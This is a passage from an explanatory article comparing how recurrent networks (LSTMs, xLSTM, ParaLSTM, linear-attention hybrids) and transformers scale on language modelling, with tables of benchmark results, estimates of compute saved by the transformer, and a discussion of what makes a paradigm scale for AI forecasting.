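| xLSTM | 8,192 | 0.047 | 0.050 | xLSTM |

None of the redesigned networks' exponents trails the transformer's by more than 0.005, while the plain LSTM's trails by 0.011. The recurrent networks have lower loss than the transformer only in the experiments with long contexts, where attention takes a lot of compute. Each row comes from a different group with different data and tuning, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

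### An LSTM with 7 billion parameters

ParaLSTM is much closer to the original LSTM than the linear designs. Danieli and colleagues trained it at four sizes from 400 million to 7 billion parameters, along with ParaGRU, a similar adaptation of the gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM). They compared both with Mamba-2 and a transformer, and set each model's number of training tokens by the compute-optimal rule for transformers. The table gives the results at 7 billion parameters. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense and are scored in per cent, with no examples in the prompt.

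| Model | Perplexity | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 69.7 | 63.8 |
| ParaLSTM | 9.16 | 62.9 | 59.1 |
| ParaGRU | 9.19 | 65.8 | 59.8 |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 62.2 | 60.9 |

A nonlinear recurrent network can reach a slightly lower loss than a transformer at a size that would have been impractical for an LSTM trained step by step. Danieli and colleagues say they wanted to show this was possible, not to propose a better network.

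Besides a different cell, the recurrent models had short convolutions and gated connections borrowed from Mamba, which the transformer lacked. Short convolutions are useful in language models on their own. All four models are the same size, so the table doesn't show how quickly each architecture improves with size.

The nonlinear update helped in separate tests on artificial tasks, which used a single layer of each kind. One task was parity, in which the network has to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. ParaLSTM and ParaGRU solved it perfectly, while Mamba-2 and attention did little better than guessing. But Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity on text, so this kind of ability evidently matters little for the average loss.

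### What the redesigns show about the original LSTM

The similar slopes suggest that a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory need not have a much smaller scaling exponent than a transformer. xLSTM and the models in Shen's study all have such a memory, and their loss fell about as fast as the transformer's at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. A matrix memory is not essential for a good loss either, since ParaLSTM did well with memory vectors like those of the original LSTM. However, a fixed-size memory still limits how much these networks can recall from earlier in their input.

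Slow sequential training is a more plausible cause, though an indirect one, because it kept researchers from tuning LSTMs at scale. Most of the redesigns also place the recurrent cell in a transformer-style network, with many layers, skip connections, normalization and a fully connected network after each cell. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had a single recurrent layer and lacked this structure, so part of the gap they measured may come from the rest of the network rather than the recurrent cell.

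None of these experiments trained the original cell, with its full recurrent matrices, at a comparable scale. ParaLSTM removes the direct mixing between memory entries, and the linear designs remove the gates' dependence on the previous state as well. Either change could make training easier or remove a useful capability.

Whether a gated linear recurrence still counts as an LSTM depends on the purpose. Its central equation is the LSTM's, with a forget gate and an input gate, but a layer's memory no longer affects what that layer adds or forgets. Stacking layers restores some of this dependence, since an upper layer's gates depend on the memory of the layer below. For questions about scaling, it is safer to treat the linear networks as a new architecture in the recurrent family. Their results are good evidence that recurrence can scale on text, but weak evidence that the LSTM of 1997 or 2017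 would have.

### Why attention layers came back

The linear models in Shen and colleagues' study were much worse than LLaMA at finding a specific item in a long text. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter versions. In the retrieval test, the researchers hid a question and its answer in a long passage and then asked the question. The common-sense score is an average over seven tests.

| Model | Common sense | Retrieval |
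|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 58.6 | 20.5 |
| HGRN2 | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| cosFormer2 | 57.9 | 23.6 |

When the group doubled the training context from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, LLaMA's ability to retrieve roughly doubled, while the linear models failed on the longer texts. This is consistent with the limit on how much a model with a fixed-size memory can copy.

A few attention layers solve most of this problem, because they keep the keys and values of every word. Experiments on the best ratio of linear to attention layers have reached similar answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared three generations of linear layers, alone and in hybrids, and recommended three to six linear layers for each full attention layer. At that ratio, hybrids with good gating matched a transformer's recall while storing far fewer keys and values. The models had at most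 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio could differ in larger models.

*Every Attention Matters* (2025), a report by the developers of the Ring-linear models, fitted loss against compute for several ratios of linear layers to attention layers. The hybrids had a lower loss than the pure transformer throughout, and a ratio of seven to one did well at large budgets. The developers chose that ratio for their larger model and four to one for the smaller. They were testing a design they went on to release, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

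Some developers use sliding-window attention instead, in which each word attends only to a fixed number of recent words. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) points out that this keeps the model's memory use constant however long the text becomes. However, the model can then use information from before the window only through the recurrent layers' compressed memory, or indirectly through several layers of windows.

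### Large hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Hybrids are no longer limited to research models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined 12 public models of up to 397 billion parameters from four hybrid families. The table lists some recent designs, and its last column shows how many of the layers that move information between positions are attention layers.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Share of attention layers |
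|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H 8B (2025) | NVIDIA | Mamba-2 | 4 of 28 |
| Nemotron-H 56B (2025) | NVIDIA | Mamba-2 | 10 of 64 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | Kimi Team | Kimi Delta Attention | a minority |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 (2025) | Ring-linear developers | linear attention | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Qwen Team | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B (2026) | Allen Institute for AI | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |

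Qwen3-Next (2025), an earlier model from the Qwen Team, also uses Gated DeltaNet. Commercial adoption shows that these companies considered hybrids good enough to deploy, but a company may choose a hybrid to save memory even if its loss is no lower than a transformer's.

Olmo Hybrid provides the clearest evidence on loss. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built it to match Olmo 3, a transformer from the same non-profit institute, as closely as possible. They replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, which make up three quarters of its layers, with Gated DeltaNet layers. The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters and trained at about the same speed.

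Gated DeltaNet stores values in a matrix *S* under keys, much as xLSTM does, but it can erase the old value stored under a key before it writes a new one:

S_t = α_t·S_(t−1)·(I − 2β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + v_t·k_tᵀ

The factor α shrinks everything in the memory. If β is one half, the layer removes whatever it had stored under the current key. If β is close to 1, the stored value changes sign, and a layer can use repeated sign changes to track whether something has happened an odd or even number of times. With this extension, a linear recurrence can do the kind of state tracking that Mamba cannot. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone.

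Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5, and matched its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller matched models and fitted scaling laws to them. The hybrid and the transformer had indistinguishable exponents, and the hybrid's advantage came from a lower data coefficient. The best-controlled evidence on hybrids therefore points to a saving that stays roughly constant as scale increases.

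After the main training phase, Olmo Hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6), even though the theory concerns code. A second phase with selected data put it slightly ahead on code too. The theoretical argument may still be correct, but these scores do not show that the extra expressive power caused the lower loss.

### Memory and speed at long context

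The strongest practical argument for recurrent layers is that their memory use does not grow as a trained model processes more text. Merrill and colleagues give the memory one layer uses after 32,000 tokens, assuming Olmo 3's dimensions.

| Layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 512 MiB |
| Full attention with shared keys and values | 128 MiB |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens, with sharing | 16 MiB |
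| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB |

In a hybrid, the remaining attention layers limit how much memory is saved. A 32-layer model that shares keys and values needs 4,096 MiB with full attention in every layer, and about 1,050 MiB with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers. But a transformer with sliding windows in those same layers needs only about 1,410 MiB, so replacing the windows with Gated DeltaNet saves just a quarter of that. Olmo Hybrid's 35 per cent saving in training tokens is a separate and arguably more surprising benefit.

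On RULER, a set of long-context retrieval and reasoning tests, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 with 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this difference comes from the hybrid's new way of handling word positions. With the method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, with 95.8 to the hybrid's 92.8.

Speed also depends on the length of the text. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTMs and transformers of the same size took similar times to process short prompts. With 16,000-token prompts, xLSTMs produced their first token in 30 to 50 per cent less time. The time for each later token stayed constant for xLSTMs but increased with prompt length for transformers. At 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM generated text faster than the smallest transformer. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* reports earlier findings that, in training, linear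 layers process more tokens per second than attention only when the context reaches about 8,000 tokens. On shorter texts, linear layers would save little training time, even if they lowered the loss.

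## The historical record: large trained systems and statistics of progress

The redesigned recurrent networks scale well on text, but none of them uses the original LSTM cell. In the two years before transformers took over, engineers trained very large LSTMs close to the original design, and the results show whether LSTMs had stopped improving by then. Researchers have also used statistics on hundreds of published models to estimate how much compute the transformer saved.

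### LSTMs at the limit of GPU memory

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) introduced a common test of large language models at the time in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. The benchmark has about 0.8 billion words of training text, and a model based on counts of five-word sequences reached a perplexity of 67.6. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) at Google trained LSTMs of increasing size on this benchmark.

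| LSTM | Weights in the recurrent layers | All parameters | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 2.4 million | 0.82 billion | 54.1 | 3.99 |
| 1,024 units | 4.7 million | 0.82 billion | 48.2 | 3.88 |
| 2,048 units | 9.4 million | 0.83 billion | 43.7 | 3.78 |
| 8,192 units | about 151 million | 3.3 billion | 32.2 | 3.47 |
| Two layers of 8,192 units | about 151 million | 1.8 billion | 30.6 | 3.42 |

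The second column is calculated from the layer sizes. It is a better measure of size than the total, because the vocabulary has 793,471 words and almost all the parameters are in the tables that convert words to vectors and back.

The first doubling of the recurrent weights lowered the loss by 2.9 per cent and the second by 2.5 per cent. The step from 2,048 units to the two-layer model, equivalent to four doublings, lowered it by an average of 2.4 per cent per doubling. The larger models also had wider word vectors and more dropout, so this is only a rough scaling curve, but it shows no plateau. Longer training also kept lowering the perplexity. On 32 GPUs, the best model reached 35 after five days and 32.5 after ten, and the best result, 30.0, took three weeks.

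Jozefowicz and colleagues stopped at the largest models that fitted into a GPU's memory. Data were also becoming a limit, since even the 2,048-unit LSTM overfitted if it trained for long enough. One pass over the text with the two-layer model took about 7 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule, seven times the compute of the largest LSTM run in Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

The benchmark suited LSTMs in one respect, because its sentences are in random order and a model gains nothing from retaining earlier ones. An LSTM that makes little use of text beyond the last hundred words therefore loses almost nothing on it.

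*Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) also predicted further gains from larger networks. Enlarging its LSTM, which reads one character at a time, from 7 to 30 million parameters lowered word-level perplexity from 93.3 to 82.4.

The largest LSTM-based models came a year later. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) inserted a layer with thousands of small "expert" networks between two LSTM layers and sent each word through only a few of them. This mixture-of-experts design reached 137 billion parameters. On a corpus of 100 billion words, perplexity improved up to about 68 billion parameters and then got worse. This is the only sign among these systems that adding parameters had stopped helping, and Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the experts were used too sparsely. The extra parameters were in the experts,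 so the result is weak evidence about the LSTM layers.

### Rivals and a dissenter

Convolutional networks nearly matched LSTMs on this benchmark just before the transformer appeared. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin et al., 2017) reported a perplexity of 31.9 with eight GPUs, close to the two-layer LSTM's 30.6. Widening the context helped, but the gains shrank sharply beyond about 40 words, even on whole Wikipedia articles. As with Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs, the diminishing returns came from adding context rather than from increasing model size.

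In OpenAI's first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford and colleagues replaced their 12-layer transformer with a single-layer LSTM of 2,048 units and kept the rest of the method the same. The average score on language tasks fell by 5.6 points, and the LSTM did better on only one data set. They tested only one size of each architecture, so the result doesn't show whether the transformer also improves faster with scale.

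Merity (2019) wrote *Single Headed Attention RNN* to object to the rush towards transformers and to show that the field might have developed in another direction. He trained the SHA-RNN, a small stack of LSTM layers with simple attention, on a single GPU in about a day. It needed about 1.07 bits per character to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, while a transformer with five times as many parameters needed 0.99. This is good evidence that LSTMs could still be improved with little compute in 2019. But the SHA-RNN is an early hybrid because it contains attention, so it can't show how well a pure LSTM would have done.

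None of these experiments shows that LSTMs stop improving as they get larger. Hardware limits kept the largest experiments from scaling further, and researchers then switched to an architecture that gave better results and trained faster.

### Inferring progress from published models

Historical models differ in size, data and training method as well as architecture, so comparing two of them rarely isolates one cause of a difference in performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the causes statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests. For 231 of these models, they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the perplexity on one of three standard test sets.

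They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and data. The effective quantities grow exponentially with the year *Y*:

N_eff = N·e^(g(Y − Y₀))  and  D_eff = D·e^(h(Y − Y₀))

For example, if a 2020 model matches a 2018 model while using half as many parameters and the same data, effective parameters have doubled in two years. The fit finds the rates *g* and *h* that best explain all the models together. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

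Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warn that some improvements may help only at large scale.

The estimate of total algorithmic progress is also more certain than the estimates of its parts. By the central estimates, effective data doubled about every nine months, while effective parameters took more than ten years to double. But neither rate is statistically significant by itself, because a higher rate for one can offset a lower rate for the other in the fit. Longer contexts may also account for some of the progress. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent of the reduction from better algorithms.

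### How much the transformer saved

To measure how much the transformer contributed to progress, Ho and colleagues added a constant that multiplies the predicted loss of the 103 transformers but not that of the 127 other models, most of them recurrent. In this fit, the transformer lowered the loss by 4.6 per cent. Loss falls very slowly with compute, so the other models would need 7.2 times as much compute (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7) to get the same reduction. The gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

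Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much higher estimate, about 60 times, to Ho and colleagues. The number appears to come from Hernandez and Brown (2020), which Ho and colleagues cite. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent network to reach the same quality in English-to-French translation. That comparison covers one task, and the gain includes three years of other improvements.

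A third estimate comes from Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They distinguish improvements that help at every scale from those that help only with large amounts of compute, and put the transformer in the second group. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a member of the team, gives the transformer's gain as 10 to 50 times at large scale. The team's experiments tested changes within a transformer of 165 million parameters, so they did not independently measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

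| Source | Compute saved by the transformer | Scale | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 61 times | translation systems of 2014 and 2017 | comparison of two systems |
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7) | 10^25 FLOP | statistical fit |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 times, as Gundlach and colleagues quote it | about 10^19 FLOP | literature and small tests |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 77 times | compute levels of 2017 | extrapolated experiment |

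The last three rows support one another less than their overlapping ranges suggest. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the transformer changes only the coefficient, so its gain barely depends on scale. At 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 6.6 times. The gain that Gundlach and colleagues report depends strongly on scale and is an extrapolation. If compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate they use, their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10^18 in 2017. Even the 2017 figure is more than ten times the compute of their largest run.

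Ho and colleagues tested formulas with varying exponents, including some that changed over time. These predicted the loss of models left out of the fit about as well as the preferred formula, so the historical data cannot show whether new methods lowered the scaling curve or made it steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores instead of perplexity, also leaves this unresolved because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute to test for scale dependence.

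### The extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Gundlach and colleagues started from a discrepancy between their first, small-scale tests and Ho and colleagues' extrapolation. In those tests, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. Multiplying this by estimates from the literature for mixtures of experts (2 times), better data (3 times) and better tokenizers (1.6 times) gives a total gain of about 76 times. The extrapolation gives 22,000 times, which is about 290 times larger.

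A difference in exponents could close most of that gap, because an advantage that grows with compute would be far larger in 2023 models. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and divided the result among the changes they studied.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with the older division of compute | 352 times |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 times |
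| Newer transformer components and mixtures of experts | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

The older division of compute follows the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. At this budget, it gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, less than one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and by more at larger budgets. The 352-fold advantage over the LSTM is for a badly balanced transformer, so a well-balanced one has an advantage of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300 times.

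The rounded fits reproduce this figure. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2017-style transformer's removable loss is about 0.81. The LSTM's was 3.36 at 10^16 FLOP, so it would have to fall by a factor of 4.2 to match. With an exponent of 0.067, that requires roughly 1.8 billion times as much compute (4.2^(1/0.067)). The LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1,400 times the transformer's compute. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, so this calculation takes a line fitted over one order of magnitude and extends it by eight more.

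If the LSTM rather than the transformer had the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same fits would give only about a 230-fold gain.

The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in the exponents could explain the rest. They also date the 22,000 from 2012, while Ho and colleagues count it from 2014.

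If an architecture's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of identical mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always 2 times that of ordinary transformers. Such an advantage would tend to appear as yearly algorithmic progress in Ho and colleagues' main formula, because that formula gives all architectures the same exponents.

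### What a small error in the exponent does

Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. They kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and changed only the slope beyond it. The middle columns of the table are calculated from the rounded fits, and the last column gives the published totals.

| LSTM exponent | Compute the LSTM needs | Multiple of the transformer's compute | Published total gain |
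|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0735 (gap 25 per cent smaller) | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | about 210 | 485 times |
| 0.067 (as fitted) | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | about 1,400 | 3,360 times |
| 0.0605 (gap 25 per cent larger) | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | about 14,000 | 35,860 times |

The total thus changes by a factor of 74 as the LSTM's exponent varies between 0.0735 and 0.0605. An error of that size in the exponent is easy to make. With an exponent of 0.0735, the LSTM's removable loss at the top of its tested range would be only 0.04 below the fitted value. If tuning lowered the loss of the largest LSTMs by that much and did not help the smallest, the total would fall from 3,360 to about 485.

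A harsher variant of the analysis changes the exponent but keeps the coefficient, which gives totals from 17 times to 2.16 million times. This overstates the uncertainty, because it changes the predicted loss even where Gundlach and colleagues measured it. For example, with an exponent of 0.0605 and the old coefficient, the LSTM's removable loss at 10^16 FLOP would be 4.3 instead of 3.4. The narrower range is therefore fairer, but it still includes both Ho and colleagues' 22,000 and totals 45 times smaller, so the two studies are compatible but do little to confirm each other.

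Gundlach and colleagues also refitted the curves with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2, which changed the total far less than changing the exponents did. In all these variants, the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the better division of compute, account for most of the gain.

The experiment by Gundlach and colleagues supports the view that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. So does the change in how compute is divided, since its benefit grows with scale under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far, however, in stating that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that this is so, because their LSTM slope comes from one study with models of at most 20.5 million parameters.

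### Compute budgets that follow good algorithms

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a problem with any attempt to infer progress from historical models. Ho and colleagues' formula assigns every laboratory the same quality of algorithm in a given year, but some laboratories are ahead of others, and laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. The fit therefore mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute and data.

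If laboratories with better methods also use more data, their models are better for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole improvement to data and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let laboratories use less data, the formula overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year is estimated at 16.5 per cent when the correlation between method quality and data is 0.5, and at 93 per cent when it is −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the laboratories differ.

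Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit gives a data exponent of 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so a first guess is that the rate is nine times too high. Dividing it by nine would reduce a gain of 22,000 times to its ninth root, or about 3 times, which is less than the 7.9 times that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly at a small scale. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data.

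The same bias could affect the transformer's share in either direction. After 2018, developers gave their largest budgets to transformers because transformers had done well. The historical record therefore includes few LSTMs trained on comparable budgets, and any formula fitted to it must estimate how large LSTMs would perform from the results of small ones.

### Better data at the same time

Training text improved during the same years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much this contributed to pretraining progress between 2019 and 2025. They trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven text collections, one of each per year, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, a small set of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

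Because losses on different texts can't be compared, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. When both changed together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. The six-year gain is well below 44, the product of the separate gains, and the yearly rate is well below Ho and colleagues' factor of about 3.

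This matters for the historical estimates because Ho and colleagues cannot distinguish better data from better use of data, and in their central fit they attribute nearly all progress to data efficiency. Part of the 22,000-fold gain they estimate may come from cleaner text. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, the research institute where several of Ho's co-authors worked, now says most of the progress might come from data quality and a few scale-dependent changes.

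However, this finding does not reduce the measured gap between LSTMs and transformers, because all of Patel and Han's recipes are transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures on the same text. Patel and Han also used models too small to benefit from changes that matter mainly at large scale or in long contexts. They argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that measuring compute savings at 10^19 FLOP would miss.

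### The LSTMs that nobody tuned

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers abandoned LSTMs before learning how to train them at scale. Newer training methods can considerably improve old networks. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Karpathy (2022), who reduced the error rate of a 1989 convolutional network by 60 per cent by modernizing its training while keeping its size the same. ResNets had also gained almost 3 points on ImageNet from modernized training.

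Researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent unsuitable for training transformers, until some found settings that made it nearly as good as the usual optimizer. With those settings, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold difference in compute between the two. LSTMs have had no comparable effort at scale, so neither the historical record nor the 2025 experiment shows how well they would scale if they had.

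A better test would not require a large laboratory. Patel and Han ran many combinations at up to 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run. At that budget, the fitted curves predict that an LSTM needs about 50 times as much compute as a modern transformer. If the exponents were equal, the gap would stay at its 10^17 FLOP value of about 14 times. Careful tuning at several sizes up to 10^19 FLOP should distinguish these two predictions.

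## What forecasters mean by a paradigm that scales

Many predictions about AI start with an estimate of how much compute developers will be able to buy in a given year, which the forecaster converts into a level of capability. The conversion works only if the methods in use produce better results as compute grows, and a paradigm that scales is one for which this is true. A paradigm includes the training objective and the data as well as the architecture. GPT-3's paradigm, for example, was a transformer trained to predict the next token in text from the web.

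### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, state the assumption as a formula. They forecast the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI agent with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecast makes the horizon *Y* a function of training compute *C* and a multiplier *A* that stands for better algorithms:

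Y = F(A·C)

In the model, the multiplier's growth rate depends on the compute used for experiments. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. The model can fit both trends only if *F* is a power law, so that each doubling of *A·C* multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would double every 14 months.

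OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If so, agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. If they have to succeed at 80 per cent of the tasks instead of half, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose along a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Correcting for models that were not trained compute-optimally made the line straighter. But both families are transformers, so the check can't show whether other architectures would have the same slope. METR has measured faster growth since 2024, so a constant rate is a rougher approximation than it seemed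 in 2025.

### Five tests of a scaling paradigm

An extrapolation is safer when the fitted line spans many orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM fit spans about one order of magnitude, and their estimate for 2023 extends it by eight more.

Predicting the loss of a much larger model before anyone trains it is more convincing still. Transformers passed this test in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The essayist Gwern Branwen, an early advocate of scaling, admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) to having expected the curve to bend at around 100 billion parameters, because several other large models' results seemed to be falling off. GPT-3's loss instead stayed close to the line that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to much smaller models. A correct prediction does not prove that the recipe was the best available. Kaplan and colleagues'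 forecast held up for models trained with the split of compute between parameters and data that they recommended, but that recommendation turned out to be wrong.

A forecaster also needs the architecture's scaling curve to be at least as steep as its rivals'. If the curve is shallower, a rival will eventually overtake the architecture, and a forecast based on the original curve will be too pessimistic.

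The inputs must be things a developer can buy more of, such as chips, electricity and data. Spending more does little to speed up steps that must run in order. A developer with ten times as many chips can train a larger LSTM or process more texts at once, but can't get through a single long text ten times faster.

Finally, loss has to track useful performance, and even the transformer meets this condition only in part. The scaling law predicted GPT-3's loss but not what the model would be able to do at that loss. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that its scores on standard benchmarks did little to indicate how flexible its writing would be.

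| Test | Fully connected network | CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit over many orders of magnitude | Partly: a power law, but only in small networks | Mostly: a 275-fold range of compute on images | Partly: up to three orders of magnitude in data, one in compute | Yes |
| Correct prediction of a larger run | No known case | Only at small sizes | Only at small sizes | Yes, for GPT-3 |
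| Slope no worse than rivals' | Unknown, but far behind at equal compute | Yes on images, no for older designs on text | Probably not on text | Yes on ordinary text, apparently not on DNA |
| Inputs that money can buy | Partly: needs unusually many examples | Yes | Partly: steps must run in order | Yes, though long texts are expensive |
| Loss tracks useful performance | Poorly on text | Well on images, poorly on text | Probably poorly where recall matters | Mostly |

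The transformer leads in the second row partly because nobody has trained an LSTM or a fully connected network at a scale that would properly test a prediction. Their entries in that row therefore reflect missing evidence rather than failure. The LSTM's weakness in the fourth row is a real property of the architecture, and it also helps explain why nobody trained larger ones.

The CNN's entries depend on the type of data. In 2023, a forecaster could have extrapolated from CNNs about as safely as from transformers for image recognition, but the same extrapolation would have gone wrong for text. A claim that an architecture scales is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of data.

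### Are architectures interchangeable?

Branwen defines the scaling hypothesis as the claim that intelligence results from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience at a very large scale. He proposes that a large network works like a collection of many smaller sub-models. Those that memorise examples or exploit shortcuts learn fastest, and on a small data set they are good enough. A large and varied data set contains too much to memorise. A network can store thousands of sums but not every sum on the web, so a sub-model that actually adds eventually predicts better.

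This mechanism does not require attention. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes GPT-3's architecture as an obsolete design from 2018, kept mainly because the software already worked. It also suggests that complicated attention mechanisms may be unnecessary at scale, because fully connected networks do surprisingly well on many tasks.

On a stronger version of the view, networks can fail in many ways, but those that succeed all do so because signals and gradients pass through them without exploding or dying out. Once a network meets that requirement, the argument goes, differences in inductive bias stop mattering at fairly modest budgets. The view is only that the known architectures are close to one another, so someone can hold it and still expect much better ones to exist.

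Several experiments support it. Sun and Iyyer's window model gained far more from skip connections than it would have from matching the transformer. CNNs and vision transformers reached similar accuracy with similar compute, and redesigned recurrent networks have nearly the same scaling exponents as transformers.

Plain fully connected networks (MLPs) are the hardest case for this position. Branwen's follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), expected that MLPs might replace attention because "it all washes out at scale". A later note says this is still plausible but concedes that MLPs "have remained distinctly inferior" and that nobody uses them in practice. Its example is MLP-Mixers, which share weights across positions, so the concession concerns networks with much more built-in structure than a plain MLP.

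The opposing view is that the right architecture was a necessary step. Its defenders point to the networks that psychologists built in the 1980s and 1990s to imitate how children learn language. Most were fully connected, and they struggled even with the past tense of English verbs.

Suppose a network has a separate input unit for every word at every position, and "dogs" never appears in fifth place in the training text. The unit for "dogs" in fifth place is then always zero, so training never changes its weights from their random starting values. When "dogs" does appear in fifth place, the network responds to it at random. More data helps only by covering more combinations of word and position. Sharing weights across positions avoids this problem.

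Defenders of this position also object to treating inductive bias as a single quantity that scale makes unnecessary. Self-attention drops a CNN's assumption that nearby items belong together but keeps its shared weights. A network that kept the assumption but dropped the shared weights would not obviously have more inductive bias than a transformer, but it would probably do badly on text.

Both positions accept that a network must meet some minimum requirements before scale can help, but they differ on how many. If stable training is the only requirement, almost any modern network will do. The evidence suggests that networks trained on text must meet more requirements, including shared weights, parallel training and some way to retrieve distant words. Retrieving distant words matters more for particular tasks than for the average loss.

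### A forecast of 80 per cent

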